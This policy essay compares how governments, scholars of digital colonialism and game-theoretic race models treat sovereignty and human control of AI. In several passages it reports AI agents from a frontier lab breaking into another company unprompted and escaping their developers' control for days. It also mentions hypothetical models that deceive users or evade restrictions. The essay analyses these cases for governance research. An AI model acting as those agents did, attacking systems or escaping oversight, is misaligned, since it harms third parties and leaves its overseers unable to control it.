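The wider politics of the meeting also favoured industry. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, made simplifying regulation central to its programme. Carolan notes that this includes the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the EU's data-protection law and the AI Act that critics think favour business over human rights. Ireland's AI summit in October had no civil society organisations on its agenda.

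### The September call for mandatory testing

Seven weeks before the Dublin meeting, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for more specific measures, namely mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). NewsIreland.EU reported the same day, in *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026), that Micheál Martin, the Irish leader who later hosted the Dublin meeting, had endorsed a joint declaration on oversight of advanced models at the UN General Assembly. The declaration was probably the same text as the leaders' call.

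Governments can seek both sovereignty and human control over AI. The Commission, for example, supported the call three months after proposing its sovereignty package. An international body with real powers would take some authority away from states, including those that asked for it. In the same month as the call, large American technology companies signed a code of conduct that The Brussels Times describes as voluntary and non-binding, so the governments were asking for more than the companies had offered.

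But the call is still a request, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The word "possible" also leaves open whether the international body would ever exist.

### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Burnham combined sovereignty and human control more closely than the Dublin agenda did. In a statement his office published on 30 November 2026, he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", then immediately warned of AI that could build itself without human control, a danger the AI Security Institute had briefed him on by letter. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its year leading the G20 to seek human control "at every level" of AI development, and that he wanted the group to sign the Manchester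 Compact in November 2027.

The proposed compact has four guardrails:

1. AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

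The first guardrail is a good short definition of human control. The second and third would make it easier to tell whether humans have control. The fourth mixes a hope about what AI is for with the prevention of misuse, which is a separate problem.

None of the four guardrails gives a government the power to stop anything. Under the third, an independent expert could find that a developer is not managing a risk, but the text does not specify what would happen next. The first requires that "we" can step in, but "we" might mean the company's engineers, its home government or all the signatories together. Burnham's remark about elected governments suggests that governments should make the final decision. If so, the compact needs another guardrail that gives them that authority.

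The guardrails also omit the quotation's reference to elected governments, mentioning only "governments and the public". This may be deliberate, since the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers were not chosen in free elections. A compact that reserved AI's future for elected governments would exclude at least one country that builds frontier models. Burnham can appeal to popular sovereignty at home, but he would probably have to drop it to get the agreement he wants. That is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to keep AI systems under human control, because a laboratory in a dictatorship can also lose control of a model. It would do less for people who want the public to decide how far AI goes.

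The same statement includes both a planned law and a request. The cyber-security law would require British hospitals, energy companies, data centres and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and they could face tougher fines. Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models. This difference partly reflects the limits of British power.

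Burnham also opened the institute's expertise to other countries. This offer may do more than anything else in the statement to combine sovereignty with human control, because a government with no frontier laboratory could learn what the models do without building one. That government would depend on Britain for the knowledge, as Britain depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

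President Trump, the host of that meeting, is the main obstacle. ABC News reports that he has made winning the AI race against China a top priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. In a September post, he wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that America has one. Trump is unusually clear about who should have control. His answer makes human control a by-product of national control, but American authority over OpenAI did not stop the agents in July.

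### China, BRICS and the Delhi summit

China combined sovereignty and human control in one document before most other governments did. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, calls on suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and to obey their laws. It opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also calls on AI developers to always keep AI under human control, and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

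The initiative calls on states and companies to respect sovereignty, which guards against foreign interference or a technological blockade. It also calls on developers to keep AI under human control, where the danger is the AI system itself. It does not explain how the two demands fit together.

Sovereignty and human control can conflict. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has begun to deceive users, and withdraws it everywhere within the hour. Human control has worked as it should. But the Chinese initiative also opposes barriers that disrupt the global AI supply chain, and a hospital in Jakarta that loses the model has suffered such a disruption. In June, after the shutdown of Anthropic's models, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said in a speech in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans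 seek checks on American dominance*). A country with a right to such access could also object to a safety recall.

A sensible agreement would distinguish a recall for safety from a cut-off for political advantage, and would require the supplier to give evidence. The American order of June was unpublished, and other countries could not tell which of the two it was. Neither the Chinese initiative nor Burnham's statement makes this distinction.

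Official Chinese concern about loss of control has since become more explicit. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. China has promoted cyber sovereignty since 2010, so the essay is good evidence that officials strongly attached to state sovereignty can still take the risk seriously, though it is weaker evidence about what Chinese laboratories will do.

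The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's digital sovereignty and its right to make its own rules and to develop. They acknowledged that AI has risks, but their main concern was that poorer countries would be left out of both the technology and the decisions about it.

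The declaration from the February 2026 Delhi summit has a similar emphasis. Around ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. Its provisions, all voluntary, promote wider access to AI and trustworthy systems, and commit supporters to cooperate while respecting national sovereignty.

The first summit in that series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration from 28 countries and the EU that focused on frontier models and warned of unintended problems in controlling them. By Delhi, the number of countries had roughly tripled and attention to frontier risk had shrunk. The coalition appears to have dropped its demand as it grew, but it is not clear that sovereignty language was responsible. India chose the themes of its own summit, and the United States had lost interest in international safety rules. The demand was also weak from the start, since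 the Bletchley declaration, like Delhi's, was not binding.

### The answers side by side

| Text | Who is to have control? | Over what? | Against what threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Each state at home, and humans in general | AI supplied from abroad, and AI systems as such | Foreign interference and blockades, and systems that escape control |
| BRICS leaders' statement, 2025 | States, with the UN at the centre | National rules and development | Exclusion from AI and from decisions about it |
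| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers, supervised by the AI Office | The most capable general-purpose models | A model that people cannot direct, modify or shut down |
| European digital sovereignty declaration, 2025 | The EU and its member states | Infrastructure, data and key technologies | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | States, acting voluntarily | Access to AI and its benefits | Unequal access and untrustworthy systems |
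| Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed 2026 | The EU and its public buyers | Cloud services and data centres | Foreign control over the services Europe relies on |
| Call by 21 countries and the Commission, 2026 | Governments, and perhaps an international body | Frontier models | Models released without adequate testing |
| Dublin agenda on sovereignty, 2026 | Europe | The AI value chain | Dependence and falling behind |
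| Dublin agenda on risk, 2026 | Europe with international partners | Advanced AI | Harm to rights, jobs, democracy, safety and security |
| Qiushi essay, 2026 | Humanity | Frontier models | Escape from human constraints and an intelligence explosion |
| Burnham's statement, 2026 | Elected governments, and humans in general | AI's future, and AI systems as such | AI that builds itself without human control, and misuse |

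The clearest pattern is in the column on who is to have control. Texts on sovereignty name an institution, such as the EU, a member state or a public buyer, while texts on human control often refer only to "humans", "humanity" or "we". This vagueness makes them easier to sign, since no government has to concede that somebody else will have control, but harder to carry out. If a model begins to misbehave in a laboratory at night, somebody has to know whether the decision to stop it belongs to the engineer on duty, the chief executive or a regulator.

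The EU code is the main exception. It assigns duties to named developers and a supervisory role to a named office, probably because it had to work with a law. A declaration can leave unclear who holds control, but companies following the code need to know whom to notify and by when.

Official texts that include both sovereignty and human control usually do not connect them. Dublin treated them in separate discussions, and China's initiative puts them in separate clauses. Burnham came closest to connecting them by presenting elected governments as the ones who should keep AI under control, but the guardrails do not give those governments the means to do it. The AI Act contains little about sovereignty but connects the two in practice, because it lets a state use its authority over its own market to inspect and withdraw a dangerous model.

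China, the Commission and the Irish government have all endorsed both sovereignty and human control, so the texts do not support the claim that sovereignty language displaces concern about human control. The texts give some support to a weaker claim, that governments handle the two separately. Officials in charge of sovereignty can then plan computing centres without asking what will run in them, while those in charge of safety draft principles but have no budget and no industry to apply them to.

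Most of these texts also do not explicitly call for a race. The Dublin agenda comes closest, with its aim of making Europe a "leading" player. A country can become sovereign without leading, by having three suppliers and a spare computing centre. Only a few countries can lead at once, and each must stay ahead of the others to do so. When an official text combines "sovereign" with "leading", a programme meant to reduce dependence can become a programme to build a frontier model without anyone having to argue for the change.

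### Wording, motive and policy

These texts show which ideas their drafters combined, but not why. Civil servants usually negotiate the wording of a declaration, and a phrase may be there because one delegation insisted on it and the rest did not mind. Burnham may have mentioned elected governments because he believes in popular sovereignty, because he wanted to distance himself from technology companies, or because a speechwriter liked the sentence. Costa may have put competitiveness first on the Dublin agenda because he ranks it above safety, or because leaders were more likely to come prepared to debate economic issues.

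A text's silence on loss of control is also hard to interpret. A law on cloud procurement may omit the subject because its drafters were careless or because they knew that another law deals with it. The European texts look more lopsided individually than together, so the code of practice has to be read alongside the sovereignty proposals.

Translation causes a more specific problem. Chinese official language uses the word *kekong*, or "controllable", both in the standard phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers and in the phrase for AI that is safe and reliable. Xi Jinping used it in both ways at a single Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for an independent and controllable base of AI hardware and software and for AI that stays safe, reliable and controllable. The first use refers to national control and the second to something close to human control.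 Counting the word would therefore overstate China's concern about runaway AI, because the count would include a good deal of industrial policy. English has a milder form of the same problem, since "control of AI" can mean either.

Clear wording in an official text does not establish what developers or governments will do. China's developers have had an official instruction to keep AI under human control since 2023, but it is impossible to tell from the instruction alone what any laboratory in Hangzhou tests for. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the Cloud and AI Development Act, and they may change its tiers. The Manchester Compact is a proposal that would be signed in a year's time, and one of the most needed prospective signatories has already dismissed the idea.

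Successive drafts would be better evidence than final texts. If the British standards presented before Miami include a power to halt training, and the compact that the G20 signs does not, the deletion will show that somebody objected, and perhaps who. In Europe, the most relevant document is von der Leyen's financing proposal, which could require the builders of publicly funded models to accept the tests described in the code of practice. A single contract would then cover the subjects of both Dublin discussions.

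## What writing on digital colonialism says about loss of control

The BRICS leaders complained that poorer countries would be left out of AI, and scholars have made a related complaint for about a decade. Writers on digital colonialism charge that powerful companies and states use technology to extract data, labour and value from poorer countries, in a way that continues colonial rule. People take this charge seriously in countries that won their sovereignty within living memory. Many governments could join a coalition for AI safety if people who think this way also saw runaway AI as something that foreigners were imposing on them. The best-known texts mostly ignore or dismiss the danger of runaway AI, although a few writers connect it to digital colonialism.

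### What the charge consists of

Kwet's essay *Digital colonialism*, which draws on research in South African schools, starts with the ownership of infrastructure. European empires owned the ports and railways that a colony's goods had to pass through. American companies now own much of the software, hardware and network connections that poorer countries rely on.

Kwet puts permanent dependency first among the harms. Free software licences once offered a way out, because they let anyone study, change and share a program. Companies then moved programs onto their own servers, where the right to change the software is of little use because the user no longer runs it. Companies also collect data through these servers and use it to train better AI, which attracts more users and so brings in more data. In South Africa, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education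 departments, and Kwet thinks pupils who learn on a company's products may keep preferring them. Africa also depends on foreign companies for undersea cables. Mozilla, describing research by Mwema and Birhane, reports that new cable projects let Meta and Alphabet own the infrastructure that carries up to 95% of the continent's internet traffic.

*Data Grab* (Mejias and Couldry, 2024) focuses more on what the companies take. It defines data colonialism as a social order in which the continuous extraction of data from people's lives produces great wealth and inequality. Its best-known comparison is between clicking "I accept" on a page of legal terms and the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquistadors read aloud, in Spanish, to people in the Americas who did not speak it. Mejias and Couldry acknowledge that nobody is enslaved for refusing a web browser. In both cases,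 though, there is a show of consent from people who could not have known what they were agreeing to.

The comparison with colonialism has limits. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, a sympathetic critique, points out that people under colonial rule could hardly miss their subordination, whereas most users never notice companies harvesting their data. Users also enjoy the products, and many Americans own shares in the companies through their pensions. This is a good objection to calling an office worker in Chicago a colonial subject, but a weaker one where people own no shares and had little choice of product.

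Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that digital colonialism is driven by corporate agendas, whereas the old colonialism was driven by governments. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa, which made a foreign company an authority on where Africans live. Birhane's main concerns are harm to the most vulnerable and dependence on foreign products. Kenya's biometric identity scheme required documents that some ethnic and religious minorities have long struggled to obtain, so it risked shutting them out of jobs and travel. Nigeria depended on imports for 90% of its software.

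Scholars use the term "coloniality" for colonial patterns of power that outlast the colonies. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at DeepMind, look for coloniality in the AI industry. One of their examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. They use the term "ethics dumping" for this export of risky practices to places with fewer safeguards. Like Birhane, they put harm to vulnerable peoples first.

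The journalist Karen Hao applied the theory to the frontier labs in *Empire of AI* (2025). She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that companies like OpenAI amass power by dispossessing most of the world. Kenyan workers on an OpenAI contract read some of the worst material on the internet so the company could build a filter, and suffered psychological trauma. Another worker, Winnie, waited months for a labelling platform to send tasks, then worked 22 hours straight when they arrived. Hao puts these present harms first, along with the pollution and energy use of data centres.

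These writers use "colonialism" in different senses. *Colonialismo digital*, a systematic review by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo published in July 2026, searched ten databases for the term "digital colonialism" and kept 51 studies out of 1,175 records. It found that some scholars use the term as a metaphor for taking data, others for a new colonial order with technology companies at its centre, and others for the continuation of historical colonial rule by digital means. The review favours keeping the term for the third use. The choice of definition affects who can join a coalition. A German minister who calls Europe a digital colony is using the metaphor, and would have no place in a movement that reserved the word for peoples whom Europeans once ruled.

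The review was designed to sort meanings, not to count mentions of loss of control, so any judgement about those mentions has to rest on individual texts.

### How the main texts treat loss of control

| Text | Who dominates | Harm put first | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwet | American technology companies, with their government | Permanent dependency | Absent from the harms described |
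| Mejias and Couldry | Technology companies in partnership with states | Dispossession through data | Reworked as damage to values and institutions |
| Birhane | Western technology monopolies | Harm to the most vulnerable, and dependence | Dismissed |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Governments and companies in the centres of power | Harm to vulnerable peoples | Reworked as a question of whose values AI serves |
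| Hao | Frontier labs | Harm to workers and the environment | Dismissed |

Mejias and Couldry report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the promise of AI is "worth the risk of destroying the world as we know it". They then restate this risk as AI "massively disrupting social values and institutions", which is serious but not lethal. They use "loss of control" to mean people's loss of control over their personal data.

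They come closer to the policy meaning of loss of control in a 2024 interview with LSE Review of Books. They say social media companies set out to make marketing easier, but the system "has spiralled out of control" because it rewards sensational misinformation. AI safety researchers would recognise the pattern, in which a system pursues the goal its designers measured and neglects what they wanted. But the owners of a social network can change what it rewards, so when they choose not to, they still have control and are using it badly.

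Birhane rejects talk of AI as a god-like power that learns independently of its makers, writing that "People create, control, and are responsible for any system." That was true of the loan apps and surveillance cameras she discusses, but people can create a system and be responsible for it without controlling it. OpenAI's staff created the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company was responsible for them, but for several days nobody there was controlling what they did. The loss of control didn't end the company's responsibility, just as the owner of an escaped tiger is still liable for it. Birhane's moral point, that talk of autonomous machines must not excuse the people who built them, therefore holds even if the claim about control is false.

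Hao told Scientific American that AI will not develop "some kind of agency of its own". In the July break-in, agents attacked another company without anyone asking them to. This does not settle what counts as agency, but it makes the question less important. Hao also opposes building "agentic systems that take agency away from people", and would spend the money on specialised tools instead. Campaigners against superintelligence want something similar, though Hao rejects their main reason for wanting it.

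Mohamed and colleagues take technical safety more seriously than the others do. They call autonomous weapons and the safety of highly general AI "critical issues", and describe the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does. They also ask whose wishes the designers are trying to build in, which adds a question to the study of loss of control without denying the danger. They think technical safety needs a discussion of "social safety" alongside it.

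### Why most of these writers look elsewhere

Analysing something as colonialism means looking for a coloniser. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo list six definitions of digital colonialism from the literature, and in all six somebody dominates, whether "hegemonic powers", corporations, a handful of key actors or the owners of central infrastructure. One of the six requires the exploitation to be intentional. By these definitions, a system that nobody directs cannot be colonial, however much damage it does. The Ideas Letter makes a related criticism, that for many scholars the frame requires "a stark contrast between them, the colonizers, and us, the colonized".

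This explanation fits the texts well, but the subject does not require the habit. Colonial history includes many agents that escaped their masters' control. Mejias and Couldry mention that the Dutch East India Company had legal power to declare war and coin money. Britain's Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773 because the British East India Company had become rich, violent and nearly bankrupt in Bengal, months by sea from anyone who could correct it. It made little difference to Bengalis during a famine whether London or the company's local officers were in charge. A theory of empire can therefore include powerful agents that nobody at home can stop, and the people far away who suffer most from them.

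Some critics also think that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), Hao cites Altman's testimony to the US Senate during the Biden administration as an example. Senators were asking about jobs, the environment and copyright. In Hao's paraphrase, Altman replied that the real worry was "rogue AI systems extricating themselves from data centers", and the senators turned from regulating current models to regulating future ones. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* raises a similar suspicion, observing that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are "those building the very systems they warn against".

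Hao may well be right about Altman's motives, but a company can point to a real danger for a selfish reason. Although Altman's example has not come true, the July break-in showed that the worry had some basis.

The rest of Hao's account also suggests that extinction is not the industry's preferred excuse for avoiding regulation. When Altman returned to the Senate under the Trump administration, he asked for a "light-touch approach" on the grounds that America would otherwise lose to China. National rivalry had replaced rogue AI as his argument against regulating his products. Concern about superintelligence has also not distracted some politicians from the power of AI companies. Sanders and Casar attack "AI oligarchs" in the same bill that would outlaw superintelligence, a ban those companies would probably not want.

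Another possible reason is that safety institutions are mostly in rich countries, so scholars elsewhere see their work as somebody else's agenda. Mohamed and colleagues offer some support for this, citing a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America under-represented in the debate. But that review was about ethics in general, and the theory of digital colonialism also comes largely from rich countries. Of the 51 studies in the Spanish review, 36 had lead authors at institutions in the Global North, including 13 in the United States and 10 in Britain, the two countries where safety research is strongest. If those authors wrote little about losing control of AI, distance from the laboratories cannot explain it. A more important reason than geography may be that academic departments seldom talk to each other.

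The dates of these works also partly explain their silence on loss of control. Birhane published in 2020, as did Mohamed and colleagues, and Mejias and Couldry finished their book in June 2023. As late as 2025, the International AI Safety Report described loss of control as hypothetical. A scholar of Kenyan loan apps had no particular reason to write about it in 2020. Work that these authors begin after July 2026 will be a much better test of whether the theory itself leads them to omit the subject.

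### Writers who connect the two

Mohamed and colleagues fault the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for overlooking that people in the conflict zones of developing countries are the first to feel risks to peace and security. Their point is about AI in general, but it readily applies to frontier models. A government with few security engineers and much unpatched software would probably suffer more from an escaped hacking agent than the country that built the agent. Ethics dumping could happen with frontier models too. If American or European rules made it expensive to test a dangerous system at home, a company might run the test somewhere with no such rules.

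Researchers in poorer countries have themselves argued that these countries need to pay attention to advanced AI. One example is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper by the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues. People in Nairobi or Dhaka have no vote in the countries that build frontier models and own few of the companies' shares.

An early link between the two subjects came from environmental economics. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) criticized the treatment of superintelligence's risks "as a technical rather than a political challenge". It starts from sustainability and the growing role of machines in economic decisions, so readers can consider superintelligence without first accepting Silicon Valley's outlook.

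A safety campaign could also talk to digital rights activists in the Global South. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that these activists, as well as academics, have helped to develop the critique of digital colonialism. Those who already lobby over data and cables could add inspections of frontier labs to their demands. But they would need to believe that the inspections served them, and a campaign that called their existing concerns a distraction from extinction would not persuade them of that.

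### Belli's eight layers

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. He says this requires eight layers, one of which is AI safety frameworks. The others are data, software and models, computing power, connectivity, energy and minerals, education and research, and cybersecurity.

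Across all eight, Belli wants countries to have agency, the ability to make consequential choices while depending on others. Interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, lets a country change supplier. Openness lets more people examine and adapt the technology. Like Tanner and colleagues, he thinks most countries can't become self-sufficient, and he recommends that they pool computing power, research and procurement.

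The safety layer consists of "model robustness, predictability, and alignment with domestic governance standards". A robust model keeps working despite unusual inputs or an attack, and a predictable model does what its operators expect. A test for predictability might well catch an agent that finds a way around restrictions. Belli's "safety" covers human control to that extent.

The term "alignment" is less helpful because Belli uses it to mean alignment with a country's rules, while AI safety researchers use it for whether a model pursues what its developers or users intend. A model can satisfy a country's rules in every test and still behave differently once it is in use. Belli's stated purpose for the safety layer is to let states adopt open systems without exposing critical infrastructure to "operational risks or structural exploitation", which are concerns a careful customer would have.

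Belli never mentions systems that nobody controls. Suppose Brazil completed all eight layers, and a laboratory abroad then lost control of an internal model it had never offered for sale. Brazil's safety standards would not have applied to that model, because no Brazilian agency had bought it. Good cybersecurity, the seventh layer, might limit the damage, but nobody in Brazil could stop the model.

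Belli's argument would need little change to cover loss of control. He wants countries to use "cooperative digital sovereignty" to gain influence over standards that they could not gain alone. The same alliances could demand access for inspectors, incident reports and the power to require a halt, including for models that their members do not use. Belli judges a sovereignty project by whether it increases a country's ability to make independent choices, and a country cannot make choices about what is happening in a foreign laboratory if it cannot find out about it.

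### One cause

The first argument for treating dependence and loss of control as one problem is that the same companies are involved in both. OpenAI had Kenyan workers read traumatic material for its filter, and it also ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In both cases a few executives accepted a risk for other people without asking them. Mejias and Couldry object to consent based on terms that nobody could understand. Their objection applies more strongly to superintelligence, for which companies have not even written terms. American campaigners make the same argument about consent, but writing on digital colonialism makes it from further away and with better historical evidence.

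Concentrated power also makes both problems harder to correct. A company with a captive market can ignore complaints from Kenyan workers, and a company that owns the only leading model can ignore a regulator's doubts about that model for longer. Competition between such companies pushes them to collect more data, hire cheaper labour and test less. If that is right, breaking the companies' power or requiring outside consent for their projects would ease both problems.

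The labour that Hao describes connects digital colonialism and loss of control more directly. Companies teach models to behave partly by having tens of thousands of people rate the models' answers. Many of these raters are low-paid contractors who do not know which company they are working for, yet they are part of the human control that AI policy documents promise. A rater who is in the twenty-second hour of a shift and afraid of having no work next month is badly placed to notice subtle errors and has little reason to report them. Better pay and the right to raise concerns would therefore improve raters' working conditions and probably also improve safety modestly.

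### Remedies that pull apart

Dependence on foreign technology and loss of human control over AI share a cause, but the same remedy may not work for both. The usual proposal for reducing dependence is to open the technology up so that more people have it. The free software Kwet proposes would let a school run and change its own programs, and a model with published weights restores much of the freedom that cloud services took away. But if nobody in Washington can switch off a copy already running in Lagos, one means of controlling the model is also gone.

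That also makes an open model dangerous if it is capable enough. If someone built agents on such a model and lost control of them, people might have to find and shut down copies in dozens of countries. Belli recognises different drawbacks of openness. Dominant firms build open components into their own products and keep most of the profit, and a country without experts who can examine an open model remains passively dependent. He proposes "strategic openness", backed by public investment, but does not include a level of capability above which nobody should publish the weights.

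Remedies for loss of control can worsen dependence. A few laboratories are easier to inspect than fifty, so people who fear a runaway system may prefer that only a few exist. Hao observes this inside OpenAI, where those who expected utopia and those who expected extinction both concluded that they should control the technology themselves "and not democratize it". A global licensing system run by the two countries with frontier models would look much like an empire to people in Nairobi. The American order against Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly a restriction imposed in the name of security can cut off everyone abroad.

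These critics seldom ask for frontier models, which narrows the conflict. Birhane praises a tool that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants. Hao's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither system could escape human control, and sharing them freely does not reduce safety.

Few of these writers want governments to build national champions. One reason, given in The Ideas Letter, is that the most effective efforts to contain the internet within national borders have come from authoritarian states. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) are wary of the "sovereign" products that companies sell. They compare the sale of these products to twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land in producing countries and so weakened those countries' control of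 their own territory. Little of this writing encourages an AI race, though a minister who wants a national frontier model can still use its language to argue for one.

Open models near the frontier are the hard cases, and for them a bargain is more promising than either side's first preference. Poorer countries could accept limits on publishing the most dangerous weights in return for guaranteed access to safer models, computing power for local research, and seats among the inspectors with a real vote on whether a laboratory may continue. The 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons similarly offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to acquire the bomb. Most countries have kept to it, but India never signed, objecting that the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest.

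Countries have already refused in this way on a smaller scale in AI negotiations. Mohamed and colleagues recall that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it did not reflect their priorities. They would probably also refuse an AI safety agreement that offered them restrictions without access or a vote.

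## What formal models predict when more countries build advanced AI

A government can treat accusations of digital colonialism as a reason to build its own frontier model. People who fear an AI race reply that each additional builder gives the others a reason to hurry. Game theorists have modeled this argument mathematically. Their models make explicit the conditions under which another national project would make a disaster more likely, though they cannot show what any government will do.

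### A race that rewards cutting corners

The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

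The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that affects everyone, such as a loss of control. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom makes up for a lack of skill if μ is 10 but can make up for almost any deficit if μ is 1.

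Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen when a team knows its budget but not how hard the problem is. Because all the teams then face the same choice, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains es each time it wins a race it would have lost. Its expected gain is therefore εes/μ. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

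es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With e = 0.4, two teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero, while five choose 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Nobody has measured μ or e for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts.

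The derivation also shows why extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team gains the same benefit from a small cut in safety however many rivals it has, but the expected harm from that cut falls as rivals join, because the team is less likely to win and so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. Only the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e) matters, so two bitter enemies are as dangerous as five moderately hostile teams.

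### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and still expect to win, while weak teams have to take risks to compete. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, where s now denotes the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains by trying to overtake if es is greater than Δ. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to Δ/e, where the second team has nothing to gain from trying.

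With μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, and in every column it rises with the number of teams. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

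Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two rival states, in which "decisiveness" measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state has more to gain from a small cut in safety. Luck also changes the effect of openness. In one worked case with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is high and safer when it is low.

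Formal models can also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption looks doubtful after the Hugging Face break-in, which came mainly from an unreleased model. A country with no chance of winning could still lose control of an AI system it built while trying. When the loser's carelessness can also cause harm, both states choose less safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

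### New teams, enmity and pooled projects

A national project near the frontier adds a team to the race. With e = 1 and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capabilities, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. A European laboratory would be the third team if the racers are the United States and China, but perhaps the sixth or seventh if they are companies.

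In most models of racing companies, more competitors mean more danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a catastrophe probability of 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model produces only the differences between the figures. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only its share of the added danger, and that share shrinks as labs join. This version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. When each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases, which go up to five labs.

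Hostile rhetoric can raise e even if no new laboratory is built. With two teams, raising e from 0.4 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%. A politician who tells voters that dependence on foreign AI would be the end of the nation is in effect arguing for e = 1. Actions can affect e too. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models gave allies a reason to value a safe American success less, and a dependable guarantee of access would give them a reason to value it more.

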